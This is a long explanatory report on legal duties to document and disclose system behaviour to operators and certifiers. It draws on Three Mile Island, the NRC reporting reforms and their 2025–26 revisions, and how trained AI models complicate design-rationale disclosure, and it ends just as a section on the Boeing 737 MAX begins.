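# Legal duties to document and disclose how a system behaves to its operators and certifiers

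## What a disclosure duty is and what makes a feature hidden

A disclosure duty is a legal obligation to give specified information about a system to a specified recipient by a deadline. Legislatures and regulators have placed such duties on the makers of reactors, aircraft, cars, clinical software and, more recently, AI models. Several of these duties were introduced after investigations of an accident or scandal found that a machine had a function, or a way of failing, that the people operating or certifying it did not know about.

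Disclosure duties involve three parties. The developer designs the system and is legally responsible for it. Depending on the industry, it may be called the manufacturer, vendor or type certificate holder, and EU law calls it the provider. The operator, which the EU's AI law calls the "deployer", uses the system and may be a pilot, an airline, a reactor crew or a hospital. The certifier is the authority, or a body acting for it, that must approve the system before anyone uses it. A hidden feature is a function or failure mode that exists in the system but is unknown to the people who operate or approve it. A feature can therefore be hidden from some people and familiar to others. MCAS, a flight control function on the Boeing 737 MAX, was known to the engineers who wrote it but hidden from the pilots who flew with it.

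A certifier learns much of what it knows about a system during approval. A nuclear regulator grants a licence to build or run a plant after reviewing the applicant's safety analysis. An aviation authority grants a type certificate, which approves a design rather than an individual aircraft, once the applicant has shown by analysis and test that the design meets the airworthiness rules. As part of this, the developer writes a system safety assessment, which lists the ways a system can fail, grades the effect of each failure from minor to catastrophic, and estimates how likely each one is. The rules allow lower probabilities for worse effects, usually about one per billion flight hours for a catastrophic failure on a large airliner. If a failure mode is missing from the developer's list, the certifier approves the design without having considered it.

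Any disclosure duty can be analyzed by asking who owes it, to whom, what they must disclose, what triggers the duty and by when, and what enforces it. *Full Disclosure* (Fung, Graham and Weil, 2007) compares eighteen transparency policies and arrives at a similar list: a purpose, specified disclosers, a defined scope, a format and vehicle for the information, and enforcement. The list covers disclosure to the public and omits the recipient because most of the policies described their audience only in general terms. The recipient is central to duties owed to a reactor crew or a certification office.

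The American rules on toxic pollution, one of the cases that Fung and colleagues describe, show why each answer matters. Large manufacturers and users of listed chemicals owed the duty to the public, but early versions of the rules exempted power plants and mines. Companies had to state how many pounds of each chemical a plant released into air, water or ground, but not how toxic the chemical was or who was exposed to it. Reports were due once a year, whereas in safety law the trigger is more often an application for approval, a change to an approved design, the discovery of a fault, or an accident. The penalty was $25,000 per violation, but no agency systematically audited the figures, and some plants' reported pollution dropped suddenly when the company changed its method of estimating.

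### Three ways a feature stays hidden

Sometimes the developer knows about the feature and does not disclose it, as with Volkswagen's emissions software. A duty to disclose suits this situation well because the developer already has the information. The law must still deter silence, and Fung and colleagues point out that a discloser weighs the penalty according to the chance of getting caught.

In other cases somebody knew, but the message didn't get through. The British sociologist Barry Turner read 84 official inquiry reports on accidents and concluded that disasters develop over long periods in which warnings go unnoticed. *Barry Turner*, a retrospective on his work, says that during this "incubation period" events accumulate that contradict accepted beliefs about a hazard. People misread these events because their beliefs are rigid, they disregard complaints from outsiders, other information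 obscures the warning signs, or nobody wants to fear the worst.

*Organizational disasters* (Choo, 2008) uses the loss of the space shuttle Columbia in 2003 as one example of how this happens. Launch cameras recorded a piece of insulating foam hitting the left wing but did not show the damage clearly. Staff asked three times for pictures of the shuttle in orbit. NASA's Mission Management Team turned down all three requests, partly because they had not come through the proper channels and partly because its members did not believe that foam could endanger the shuttle. Columbia broke up on re-entry. Nobody was concealing anything, and the engineers would have fully complied with a duty that only required them to report. To address this kind of failure, a duty has to name a recipient and require that recipient to respond to the report. A lost warning also contributed to the reactor accident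 at Three Mile Island in 1979.

Some features are hidden because nobody knows about them. *Anatomy of a Disaster* (Downer, 2010) examines Aloha Airlines Flight 243, a Boeing 737 that lost an eighteen-foot strip of its fuselage at 24,000 feet in 1988, killing a flight attendant. Boeing had divided the aircraft's skin into ten-inch panels with straps between them, so that a crack would stop at a strap and the skin would flap open harmlessly. When engineers drove two 15-inch blades through a pressurised section to test this, the tear stayed small. They also pressurised and depressurised half a fuselage 150,000 times, twice the design-life goal, and found no major cracks. But the test fuselage was new, properly bonded and kept in a dry laboratory, whereas the Aloha aircraft dated from 1969, had faulty bonding between its metal sheets, and flew in warm salt air. Tiny cracks along a row of its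 rivets joined into one long crack, which the straps did not stop.

Downer calls this an epistemic accident, one caused by a false technical assumption that there were good reasons to hold. The tests could not expose the false assumption because the engineers had built it into the tests. He considers such accidents unavoidable, and more likely the further a system departs from established theory and experience. This one case is not enough to support that conclusion. The industry already knew that some early 737s had imperfections that cracked the skin, and the official investigators faulted the airline's maintenance. But the knowledge that mattered was how quickly small cracks could link up, and a duty to disclose could not have produced it because nobody had it.

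### What a developer can disclose

Duties also differ in the kind of information they require. A hypothetical example is an alarm on a clinic's vaccine fridge that reads the air temperature once a minute and should wake somebody if the fridge stops cooling. The alarm's maker could disclose six things about it.

| Object of disclosure | For the fridge alarm |
|---|---|
| Behaviour | The alarm sounds when the air has stayed above 8 °C for ten minutes. |
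| Failure modes | If the backup battery is flat, the alarm is dead in a power cut, which is also when the fridge stops cooling. |
| Test results | In a laboratory at 21 °C, with the door shut, engineers switched off the compressor forty times. The alarm sounded forty times. |
| Incidents | One July, a clinic found warm vaccine, a display reading 5 °C and a silent alarm. |
| Provenance | A contractor adapted the program from a wine cabinet. The sensor is a cheap part from an outside supplier. |
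| Design rationale | The program ignores any reading more than 4 °C away from the last one it accepted, because the sensor gives false spikes when the compressor starts. The engineers rejected a better sensor on cost. They assumed that the air in a fridge never really warms that fast. |

The July incident follows from the last row. A nurse props the door open in a hot room, and within a minute the air goes from 5 °C to 12 °C. The program treats the new reading as a spike and keeps the old one. The next reading, 18 °C, is even further from the old one, so the program ignores it too, and the alarm stays silent for as long as the fridge stays warm. Nobody tested a hot room with the door open. A pharmacist who had only the behaviour statement and the forty successful tests would expect the alarm to sound. With the rationale, she could work out in March that it would not, because the rationale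 contains the assumption and she can tell when her clinic will break it.

A fuller behaviour statement that included the filter would have served her nearly as well. But someone writing it from the test records would have no reason to mention the filter, which made no difference in any test. The main argument for asking for reasons as well as results is that a rationale helps a reader reason about conditions nobody thought to test.

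Incident reports can also describe a failure that nobody understands yet. When metal fatigue brought down a de Havilland Comet airliner in 1954, the wreck lay in the sea and investigators could not find the cause. Four months later, as Downer recounts, a second Comet crashed for the same reason. He expects epistemic accidents, which result from a false assumption, to recur until somebody identifies that assumption. Regulators therefore collect operating experience, meaning records of events and faults in systems already in use. A behaviour disclosure states what a system does and how it fails, whatever the reasons for its design. A provenance disclosure states who or what produced the system, and from which data and tools.

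Two definitions of design rationale are in use. Lee's workshop report gives the shorter one, proposed by a participant named Gruber, which is an explanation of why an artefact has the design it has. *What is Design Rationale?*, a page from Worcester Polytechnic Institute, adds the justification for each decision, the alternatives considered, the trade-offs and the argument that led to the choice. The difference matters in law because an engineer can study a finished machine and write an explanation of its design years later, but nobody can then supply the rejected alternatives and the arguments about them without a record or a witness.

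Human designers often leave no such record either. MIT CSAIL's *Design Rationale*, a project page from the university's computer science laboratory, attributes this to incentives, because documentation is dull, laborious and mostly benefits someone other than its writer. Bruegge (1999), in lecture slides on software engineering, lists "assurance beyond testing" among the reasons to keep rationale. The drawbacks he lists include the effort of keeping it consistent as the system changes and the scrutiny that explicit reasons invite. AI systems should therefore be compared with engineering as it was practised, in which design decisions often had no written justification. Where laws did get developers to write their reasons down, this went against ordinary engineering practice.

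### What the developer knows and what it must find out

Many disclosure duties cover only what the developer knows or has discovered. This limit is called the knowledge condition, and its wording greatly affects how much the developer must disclose. American courts have examined it most fully in product liability, the law on compensating people injured by products, under which a maker can be liable for failing to warn. Those cases concern compensation after an injury rather than reports to a certifier, but they raise the same difficulty.

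Carl Anderson, a shipyard electrician who said that asbestos products had damaged his lungs, sued their makers under strict liability, which did not require him to prove negligence. The makers wanted to show that nobody could have known of the danger at the time. In *Anderson v. Owens-Corning Fiberglas Corp* (Panelli, 1991), the California Supreme Court held that they could present that evidence. A maker must warn of risks it knew about and risks it could have known about from the science available when it made or sold the product (constructive knowledge), but not of unknowable risks. Otherwise, the court reasoned, the maker would become the insurer of everyone who used its product. An earlier California decision had added that such a rule would discourage new products. Anderson's side argued that considering what a maker could have known makes its conduct relevant to a kind of liability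 that is supposed to ignore it. The court acknowledged that other states were split, with most requiring that the risk be at least knowable.

It is also hard to establish when a developer knows something. In 2000 a medical journal published a trial by the drug company Merck. Choo reports that patients in the trial who took Merck's painkiller Vioxx were four times as likely to have a heart attack or stroke as patients on a competing drug, naproxen. Merck's chief scientist wrote to colleagues that the risks "are clearly there", but the company's position was that naproxen protected the heart and that Vioxx did no harm. It kept selling Vioxx until 2004. Under a duty to disclose known risks, people could argue throughout those four years about whether Merck knew of the risk. A duty to hand over trial results avoids that argument, because whether a trial took place is not a matter of interpretation.

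A worse defect of a condition limited to actual knowledge is that it rewards a developer for not looking. The remedy is a duty to investigate, which requires the developer to test, analyse or monitor to find out what it must disclose. Constructive knowledge is a weak form of this duty. A model jury charge from the New Jersey Courts holds a manufacturer to the standard of an expert in its field, who should keep up with scientific advances. In *Borel v. Fibreboard Paper Prods. Corp* (1973), as summarised by ELR, the asbestos makers lost because they had neither tested their products for harm nor used findings that had been public for more than thirty years. Regulators can also impose the duty directly. Fung and colleagues note that the toxic pollution rules made companies set up systems to measure their releases, often for the first time, and that those who disclose may change their practices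 because of what they learn, before any outsider reacts.

Investigation costs money, so developers fight over its scope. Aloha 243 showed that it can also miss the problem, because Boeing had investigated at length but looked in the wrong place. A duty to investigate reduces what remains unknown, but a legislator who writes one still has to specify what to test for or leave that choice to people who share the developer's assumptions.

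### Where a trained model's behaviour comes from

The duties described so far took shape around systems that people designed piece by piece. A trained AI model comes about differently. Its developer sets up a neural network, a large mathematical function whose output depends on adjustable numbers called parameters, often billions of them. The developer also chooses training data and a loss function $L$, which scores how far the model's outputs are from the wanted ones. A computer then changes the parameters $\theta$ in small steps, each in the direction that lowers the loss:

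$$\theta \leftarrow \theta - \eta \, \nabla L(\theta)$$

Here $\nabla L(\theta)$ is the gradient, the direction in which the loss rises fastest, and $\eta$ sets the size of the step. After many steps, the model behaves in ways that score well on its training data. A language model is first trained to predict the next piece of text, and later rounds reward answers that people or other programs rate highly. People write the training code, choose the data and the targets, and can give reasons for those choices, but no one writes the rules by which the finished model turns an input into an output.

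Suppose the maker of the fridge alarm replaces the old program with a small network trained on ten thousand temperature recordings, each labeled "alarm" or "no alarm". Every sudden jump in those recordings was a sensor error, so the network learns to ignore sudden jumps. When the fridge warms quickly on a hot day with the door open, the alarm stays silent, as the old program did. The maker can still disclose what the alarm does in tests, the failures it has found, the incidents clinics report, and where the recordings came from. But there is no note about spikes and no rejected sensor to disclose, and no engineer assumed that a fridge cannot warm quickly. The network learned that assumption from the data, where nobody put it on purpose. If a pharmacist asks why the alarm ignores jumps, the maker can say only that ignoring them scored well. If the maker has to disclose only what it knows,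 it has nothing to tell her about the assumption until a fridge goes warm. What is left of a duty to document and disclose a system when no human wrote its design rationale, and what would the law have to demand instead?

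## Three Mile Island and the nuclear reporting rules that followed

On 28 March 1979, a relief valve at the second reactor of Three Mile Island, a nuclear plant in Pennsylvania, opened and failed to close. Cooling water escaped through it for more than two hours while an indicator in the control room showed the valve as shut. The crew believed the reactor held too much water, so they cut back the emergency pumps that were replacing the lost water. The core overheated and about half of it melted.

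Eighteen months before the accident, the crew of a similar reactor had made the same mistake after the same failure. Engineers at the manufacturer, an engineer at another utility and several staff of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal agency that licenses reactors, had since worked out parts of the explanation, but nobody told the crew at Three Mile Island. Rogovin and Frampton, who led the special inquiry that the NRC commissioned after the accident, traced the warnings from person to person in *Three Mile Island* (1980).

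A reactor of this type keeps its cooling water liquid by holding it at about 2,200 pounds per square inch (psi). The pressuriser, a tall tank of water and steam, controls that pressure. Crews use the water level in the tank to judge how much water the whole system holds, which works in most conditions. But if the relief valve on top of the tank sticks open, steam escapes, the pressure falls, and the hot water elsewhere in the system starts to boil. The steam takes up more room than the water it came from and pushes water up into the tank, so the level rises while the reactor is running short of water. The gauge still measures the tank level accurately, but the crews at both plants did not know that once boiling begins, this level no longer shows how much water the system holds.

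### The same failure at Davis-Besse in 1977

The earlier event happened on 24 September 1977 at Davis-Besse, an Ohio plant owned by the utility Toledo Edison. Babcock & Wilcox had designed both reactors along the same lines. At 9:34 p.m., with the reactor at 9% power, a false signal cut off the water to one of the steam generators, which carry heat away from the reactor. The relief valve opened, as it should have, but its control circuit was missing a relay, so the valve opened and closed several times and then stuck open.

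The crew shut the reactor down within two minutes. At about three minutes the pressure reached 1,600 psi and the emergency injection pumps started automatically. The level in the pressuriser, which had been falling, began to rise, and at about six minutes the crew stopped the pumps. A minute and a half later the water was boiling, and soon the level gauge went off the top of its scale. Some of the crew thought cold water had shrunk the contents of the system, while others suspected a leak. At 22 minutes an alarm for high pressure in the containment building convinced one operator that water was escaping, and he closed a second valve behind the stuck one.

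The crew had followed an emergency procedure that required them to throttle the injection pumps to hold the pressuriser level. Another plant procedure required them to keep the pressure high enough to prevent steam from forming. With the relief valve open they could not do both, and the plant's documentation did not specify which requirement took priority.

Rogovin and Frampton describe the Davis-Besse event as almost identical to Three Mile Island and attribute the different outcome to luck. The Davis-Besse reactor was nearly new and had been running at very low power, so its fuel gave off little heat after shutdown. The crew also found the open valve in about twenty minutes.

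Specialists had known for years that the water level in the pressuriser could be misleading. In 1971 a Belgian safety engineer, H. Dopchie, wrote to the NRC's predecessor, the Atomic Energy Commission, that the level would rise during a leak from the top of the pressuriser. He was worried about reactors made by Westinghouse, some of which started their injection pumps automatically only when pressure and level were both low. In August 1974 a relief valve stuck open at a Westinghouse reactor in Beznau, Switzerland. The level rose above the top of the scale, and the pumps did not start for twelve minutes. There was no harm because the crew had closed off the valve within three minutes. Westinghouse concluded that the plant had behaved as predicted and did not send its report to the American regulator, which learned of the event only after Three Mile Island. Everyone involved had considered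 how the rising level would affect the automatic start signals, but not how a crew would interpret it.

### Where each warning stopped

Toledo Edison telephoned the NRC about the Davis-Besse event the next morning and later sent written reports, so the certifier knew about it from the start. NRC inspector Terry Harpster spent about a week on the review. He noticed that the crew had relied entirely on the pressuriser level, but he did not raise it because his work was about damaged equipment. His colleague Thomas Tambling, who took over, thought the crew had been right to stop the pumps, since the level had returned to normal. Tambling also saw no lesson for other Babcock & Wilcox plants, because their relief valves came from a different manufacturer. Rogovin and Frampton object that any manufacturer's relief valve can stick open.

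At NRC headquarters, Leon Engle plotted the pressure, temperature and water level on one chart. He saw that steam had raised the level and that the crew had stopped the pumps before isolating the leak, but he considered operator conduct the inspection office's responsibility. In October 1977 his colleague Gerald Mazetis drafted a note to ask that office why the crew had stopped injection based on the level. Mazetis's superior addressed the note to an official named Karl Seyfrit, who could not remember receiving it. The inquiry found no trace of it in the files of the regional office that was investigating.

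The warning at Babcock & Wilcox began with Joseph Kelly, an engineer who spent two days at the Davis-Besse plant. When he briefed his colleagues, Bert Dunn, head of the group that analysed emergency cooling, saw that the crew had stopped the pumps too early. A month later, another Davis-Besse crew prevented the pumps from starting at all. On 1 November 1977, Kelly wrote to seven managers and proposed telling every customer to leave the pumps on, once they had started, until the temperature had steadied and the pressure was rising again.

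Kelly got one answer, from Frank Walters in customer service, who replied that the crew had acted correctly given their training. Walters feared that pumps left running would fill the whole system with water and might damage the safety valves. Without realising it, the two men were also discussing different decisions. Walters was thinking of a point about half an hour into the event, when the crew had restarted the pumps by hand and then turned them off again for good reason.

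Dunn tried again on 9 February 1978. He wrote that if the reactor had been at full power with well-used fuel, it was "quite possible, perhaps probable" that the core would have been uncovered and damaged. A week later he and an engineer from customer service agreed on new wording, which said that a crew could stop the pumps if the water was more than 50 °F below its boiling point at the system's pressure. Kelly, Dunn and their colleague Robert Jones believed that the company would now send this instruction to the utilities.

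Walters was still worried about overfilling and asked for another meeting with Dunn, which never took place because other work came first. In August 1978 his manager, D. F. Hallman, sent the question to a different department. The manager there noticed only two narrow queries about pressure spikes and discharge pipes, and early in 1979 he told Hallman informally that he did not think there was a problem. Hallman later realised this could mean either that the new instruction was safe to send or that nobody needed it. He was still trying to find out which when the accident happened.

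Carl Michelson, an engineer at the Tennessee Valley Authority (TVA), a utility that was buying Babcock & Wilcox reactors, reached the same conclusion by calculation. In September 1977 he handwrote an analysis of very small leaks, in which he remarked briefly that a visible pressuriser level does not prove that water covers the core. In his typed version of January 1978, he also warned that an operator who saw a full pressuriser might turn off an injection pump. His friend Jesse Ebersole, a member of the NRC's advisory committee, passed the handwritten version to Sanford Israel, an NRC supervisor, who skimmed it and found nothing new.

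TVA sent Michelson's analysis to Babcock & Wilcox in April 1978. It was one of roughly 2,000 letters about safety that the company had received from TVA since 1970. Jones put it aside for more urgent work and replied in January 1979. He agreed that the level was unreliable on its own, but he was not alarmed and did not act on the warning, because he mistakenly thought the company had already sent out the guidance from Kelly and Dunn.

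In November 1977, Ebersole also submitted 26 questions through the licensing process for a planned plant in Oregon, including one about how an operator would interpret the pressuriser level. Babcock & Wilcox wrote about fifty pages of answers in less than ten days but did not answer that question. Dunn, the engineer who drafted the reply, did not connect it with what he had said about Davis-Besse a few weeks earlier.

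Two other warnings stalled inside the NRC. On 10 January 1978 Israel and his branch chief, Thomas Novak, warned in a note that an operator who trusted the water level reading might wrongly shut off water. They sent it to the staff reviewing plants that awaited a licence, but not to the division responsible for plants already running. In the late summer of 1978 an inspector, James Creswell, reviewed the Davis-Besse event and concluded that the crew had been wrong to stop the pumps. He and his supervisor pressed the plant, and in November Toledo Edison added an instruction to its emergency procedure for crews to check for a stuck valve first. One plant therefore had the right instruction four months before the accident, but nobody passed it to the manufacturer, NRC headquarters or any other plant.

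Babcock & Wilcox had channels for sending such guidance to plants. In August 1978 it wrote to its site managers about a different event, in California, and advised that pressuriser level and pressure together show that the system is full. It left out Three Mile Island because it thought the issue was already understood there.

Barry Turner's account of disasters as long periods of unnoticed warnings fits this history closely. Rogovin and Frampton found no conscious effort to suppress anything, and less hostility between the NRC and the industry than they had expected. They also caution that the crew at Three Mile Island ignored much of the information they already had, so they might have ignored one more bulletin. That doubt is weaker for a changed emergency procedure, because the crew at Davis-Besse stopped the pumps in line with a written instruction, which suggests that crews act on their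 procedures.

### The duty that already existed

A duty to disclose this kind of information was already in force. Congress created it in 1974, and the NRC put it into effect in June 1977 as 10 CFR Part 21, three months before the Davis-Besse event. Directors and responsible officers of companies that build, own, run or supply nuclear plants must promptly notify the NRC when they obtain information that reasonably indicates a defect in a "basic component" that could create a substantial safety hazard. The term covers parts important to safety, as well as the design and consulting services that go with them. The statute punishes those who "knowingly and consciously" fail to report.

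The warning was not passed on under Part 21, partly because it concerned the advice that led the crew to stop the injection pumps, and the engineers were looking for faults in equipment. Davis-Besse had several equipment faults, including the false signal, the missing relay and a backup water pump that did not reach full speed. A lawyer could argue that a manufacturer's operating guidance is part of the design services it sells, but nobody at Babcock & Wilcox seems to have thought of the guidance as a defective part.

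The duty also fell on senior officers, who could report only what reached them. Dunn told the inquiry that he had been ready to file a formal safety concern under the company's procedures. He did not, because he thought his informal memo had worked. Michelson considered reporting under Part 21 but decided his analysis was too tentative to be clearly reportable, so TVA sent it to the manufacturer for comment and waited nine months for a reply. A duty with this knowledge condition, which starts once information "reasonably indicates" a defect, gives even honest engineers a reason to wait until they are surer.

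Even if someone had filed a report, the crews of other plants might not have learned of it. Part 21 requires reports to go to the NRC, but it does not oblige the NRC to tell those crews. The NRC already had the data from Davis-Besse, and several of its staff had interpreted them correctly.

After the accident, the NRC enforced Part 21 against Babcock & Wilcox. In September 1979 an NRC inspector spent four days reviewing the company's reporting procedures and a Part 21 report about the two Davis-Besse events. The agency issued a notice of noncompliance in April 1980. It counted 115 days, up to the day of the accident, on which the company had failed to evaluate and report safety information or to keep adequate procedures for doing so. At $5,000 a day, the penalty would have been $575,000, but the law capped penalties at $25,000 for any thirty days, which reduced it to $100,000.

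In *Babcock & Wilcox Reply to NRC Notice of Noncompliance* (1980), the company's general manager, Guilbert, denied every allegation but enclosed a cheque for the full amount, saying that contesting the allegations would waste time and staff. The NRC accepted the payment and asked for further changes to the procedures. Because the company paid without a hearing, no tribunal decided how far Part 21 applies to instructions that need correcting.

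### The reforms

The NRC's *TMI-2 Lessons Learned Task Force Final Report* (1979), written by an internal team, set the direction for the changes. It named inattention to the human element as the main deficiency in reactor safety. Designers had tried to build a machine that would be safe whatever the crew did, and the regulator had focused its review on the machine. Rogovin and Frampton found the same inattention in the rules. The NRC did not have to approve any plant's operating procedures, and nobody required the manufacturer to check that those procedures matched the assumptions of the design.

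The NRC gathered the inquiries' recommendations in an action plan, NUREG-0660, in May 1980. In November it published NUREG-0737, which listed the approved items and their deadlines. The NRC made these items binding plant by plant, through orders and licence conditions. It also issued new reporting regulations and created a new office, and the industry set up its own institute.

| Reform | Who must tell | Whom | What | When | What enforces it |
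|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operating-experience feedback | Utility | Its own crews and staff | Safety lessons from its own and other plants | Continually | NRC orders and inspection |
| New emergency procedures | Manufacturers' customer groups, then each utility | NRC and crews | What to do for each set of symptoms, with the technical basis | Before use and at each revision | NRC review |
| Control room review | Utility | NRC | Design faults that could mislead a crew, and planned corrections | Once, by an agreed date | NRC orders |
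| Safety parameter display | Utility | Crew on shift | Live readings for the main safety functions | Continuously | NRC orders |
| Telephone notification (10 CFR 50.72) | Utility | NRC | The event and the state of the plant | Within one, four or eight hours | Civil penalties |
| Written event report (10 CFR 50.73) | Utility | NRC, and through it the public | Causes, failures, crew actions, consequences and corrections | Within 60 days | Civil penalties |
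| Operational data office | NRC analysts | Other NRC offices and the industry | Patterns across plants | No fixed deadline | No power to compel action |
| INPO event sharing | Utilities and the institute | Other utilities | Significant events and recommended changes | After screening | Peer reviews |

The rule on operating experience, item I.C.5 of NUREG-0737, responds most directly to the events of 1977. Each utility had to write procedures that named who would review reports from its own and other plants, and who would turn the lessons into changed instructions or training. It also had to make sure that the people affected understood anything too urgent to wait for routine training. Utilities had to keep unimportant material from burying the rest, and to resolve contradictory advice before passing it on. These provisions addressed Rogovin and Frampton's concern that documenting everything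 and distributing it to everyone would produce a mass of paper in which important information got lost. Unlike Part 21, the item placed an obligation on the people who receive a warning.

The new emergency procedures started from symptoms. A crew checks, for example, how far the water is below its boiling point and acts on that, whichever valve or pipe has failed. Under the old procedures, a crew had to identify the accident before choosing instructions, so a wrong diagnosis led to the wrong actions. Dunn's wording of February 1978 had used the same measure of distance from boiling, and in April 1979 the NRC ordered plants of this design to keep their injection pumps running under a similar 50-degree rule. Groups of utilities that owned the same type of reactor wrote technical guidelines with the manufacturer, the NRC reviewed them, and each utility adapted them to its plant. A crew can follow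 such a procedure without knowing the cause of the problem, which makes it a form of behaviour disclosure that works without a full explanation.

For the control room reviews, utilities compared their panels with what a crew would need in an emergency, then reported the faults to the NRC with a plan for fixing them. The safety parameter display disclosed the plant's condition to operators in real time. It put a small set of readings in one place, covering the nuclear reaction, core cooling, the soundness of the cooling system, radioactivity, and conditions in the containment building. At Davis-Besse in 1977, the relevant temperature had been on a computer printout, but the alarm printer was running too far behind for anyone to use it.

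The NRC's new office for analysing operational data was meant to notice the kinds of problems that Engle, Mazetis and Creswell had each noticed alone. Michelson became its first director. Rogovin and Frampton approved of the idea but thought the office too weak. They wanted its recommendations to take effect unless the commissioners or the head of the relevant programme ordered otherwise, and they predicted that a purely advisory office would lose touch with practical work. The NRC kept the office advisory, then closed it in 1999 and divided its work among other offices.

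#### What a plant must report

The NRC adopted the lasting versions of sections 50.72 and 50.73 in 1983, and they took effect in January 1984. Section 50.72 requires a plant to telephone the NRC within an hour of declaring an emergency and within four or eight hours of some lesser events, such as an unplanned shutdown from power. Speed matters more than explanation, so the caller need not know the cause yet.

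Section 50.73 requires the utility to explain the event in its report. The utility must describe each failed component and how it failed, the cause if known, any similar events at the plant, and what it will do to prevent another. It must also describe crew actions that affected the event, including errors and faulty procedures. When Babcock & Wilcox's manager at Davis-Besse wrote up the 1977 event, he covered only the hardware and the sequence of events, so he recorded that the crew had stopped the pumps but left out their confusion, which a report under section 50.73 would have to include.

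NUREG-1022, the NRC's guidance on the rule, addresses another failing of 1977. Under the guidance, a utility should consider whether the event would have been worse in other credible conditions, such as higher power. Ebersole had asked that about Davis-Besse within two weeks of the event, and Seyfrit had told him that the same sequence was unlikely at full power. The rule therefore includes a modest duty to investigate, but it still relies on the investigator's judgement. An engineer who believes, as Tambling did, that the crew acted properly will not report their action as an error.

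The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), which the utilities founded in December 1979, added a non-governmental channel for sharing reports of events at plants. Its programme for this, SEE-IN, picks out significant events from all the plants' reports and sends the other plants an analysis with recommendations. INPO's teams then visit each plant to check what it has done about them. The institute keeps its plant evaluations confidential, which encourages utilities to be candid but leaves the public unable to judge how well the programme works. It relies mainly on pressure from other utilities to enforce its recommendations, and insurers add to that pressure by taking its ratings into account. The pressure has some effect because an accident at one company's reactor can make all the utilities lose public support.

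### How the system performed

Ten years after the accident, the NRC reviewed the status of the recommendations made by President Carter's commission of inquiry, led by John Kemeny. *The Status of Recommendations of the President's Commission on the Accident* (1989) lists resident inspectors at every site, access to a training simulator for every utility, safety displays in control rooms, revised event reporting and a programme for sharing experience. The NRC was assessing its own work, and it mostly recorded measures adopted rather than accidents avoided. The review establishes that the reforms were made, but three later events give a better idea of whether people used the information.

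The earliest came at Salem, in New Jersey, in February 1983, after utilities were required to have feedback procedures but before the new reporting sections took effect. On 25 February two circuit breakers that should have shut the reactor down automatically failed to open, and the crew shut it down by hand about half a minute later. Investigators then found that the same breakers had failed three days earlier. That time, an operator had pressed the manual button at almost the same moment, and the utility restarted the reactor without noticing the fault, although the plant's computer had recorded it. In 1974 Westinghouse had issued advice on cleaning and lubricating the part that stuck, but the utility had not included it in its maintenance. The NRC afterwards required every utility to review each shutdown properly before restarting, and to keep its information from equipment suppliers complete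 and current.

Davis-Besse had another serious event on 9 June 1985. The plant lost its main supply of water to the steam generators, an operator pressed the wrong pair of buttons, and both backup pumps failed. The relief valve stuck open again, and an operator closed the valve behind it. The crew restored the water before the core was damaged. The safety parameter display, one of the remedies adopted after the 1979 accident, was out of order at the time. The plant had collected operating experience, as the rules required, but the NRC's investigators blamed the utility's habit of evaluating it superficially, so that it often missed the root causes of equipment problems.

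In early 2002 workers at the same plant found that leaking boric acid had eaten almost all the way through the reactor's steel lid, leaving a lining less than a centimetre thick. The industry had known for years that boric acid corrodes this kind of steel, and the NRC had warned plants about it in 1988. The agency's own review concluded that the plant, the industry and the NRC had all failed to follow up relevant operating experience. The company had also misreported what it knew, so some information was missing.

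According to ENR's *NRC Proposes Record Fine Against Davis-Besse Plant's Operator* (2005), $5 million of the proposed $5.45 million penalty was for restarting the reactor in May 2000 without fully characterising and eliminating the leak. ISHN, an industrial safety trade magazine, reports that the remaining $450,000 was for bad information given to the NRC, and that the repairs cost $600 million and kept the plant closed for two years. In 2006 the operator agreed to pay a further $28 million to settle a criminal investigation into its statements.

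These three cases are a biased sample, because investigators write long reports about events that the system failed to prevent, while a crew that reads a bulletin and replaces a part leaves almost no record. We therefore can't tell from them how often shared experience prevents failures. They do show that more reporting would have done little to prevent the events at Salem or at Davis-Besse in 1985, because the utilities already had the information they needed. In the 2002 case, an accurate report could have led the NRC to order an earlier inspection, and a disclosure duty with a serious penalty is suited to addressing that part of the failure.

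### The reporting rules in 2025 and 2026

In 2018 the Nuclear Energy Institute, the industry's trade association, petitioned the NRC to abolish the requirement to report non-emergency events by telephone, and the commission later agreed to consider this in a rulemaking. President Trump pressed for wider cuts in May 2025, when he ordered the NRC to revise its regulations as a whole (Executive Order 14300).

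The duty to report events by telephone was still in force in mid-2026. According to PolicyRisk's *NRC Renews Nuclear Event Reporting Forms, Business as Usual* (2026), the NRC was renewing the worksheets licensees can use when they call in an event, and it expected about 563 responses a year, including those from fuel facilities and users of nuclear materials as well as power plants.

The largest proposal under the order appeared on 1 July 2026. Power Magazine counts 17 measures across eight parts of the regulations and highlights those on the definition of construction, emergency preparedness, quality assurance and siting. The eight parts include Part 50, which contains both event-reporting sections, but not Part 21. The NRC calls the package its most comprehensive update to power plant licensing in decades. The topics the NRC (2026) announced for the public meetings in August included streamlined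 criteria for quality assurance. These are the internal checks that a plant and its suppliers use to find the defects they would then have to report.

Other proposals concern the reporting duties more directly. The Health Physics Society's *NRC Proposed Rules and HPS Section Assignments* (2026) lists Part 21 among the parts that a proposed licensing rule for microreactors would affect. The American Nuclear Society's *NRC proposes security regulation changes* (2026) describes a separate proposal on physical security, which covers event notifications and would replace detailed prescriptions with criteria based on performance and risk. None of these proposals would repeal Part 21 or sections 50.72 and 50.73 outright, though the final wording could still narrow what plants have to report.

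Future rules may also expire. The American Nuclear Society's *NRC proposes rule changes in response to EO* reports that the agency intends to give all its new regulations a conditional end date within five years, and the Nuclear Innovation Alliance's *Expected NRC Executive Order 14300 Rulemaking Timeline* (2026) marks the sunset rule as completed. A reporting duty with such an end date would need periodic renewal. Its supporters would then have to show what it had prevented, which would be difficult because a successful warning rarely leaves evidence of what it prevented.

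## What the certifier and the pilots were not told about the Boeing 737 MAX

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) approved the Boeing 737 MAX in March 2017 without complete information about one of its flight control functions, and airline pilots did not know that the function existed. By contrast, the nuclear regulator already had the data that could have prevented the accident at Three Mile Island.

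Lion Air Flight 610 crashed into the Java Sea on 29 October 2018, thirteen minutes after leaving Jakarta, killing all 189 people on board. Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302 crashed on 10 March 2019, six minutes after leaving Addis Ababa, killing 157. On both flights a sensor gave a false reading, and software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) responded by repeatedly pushing the nose down. The FAA grounded the 737 MAX three days after the second crash.

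### Why Boeing added MCAS

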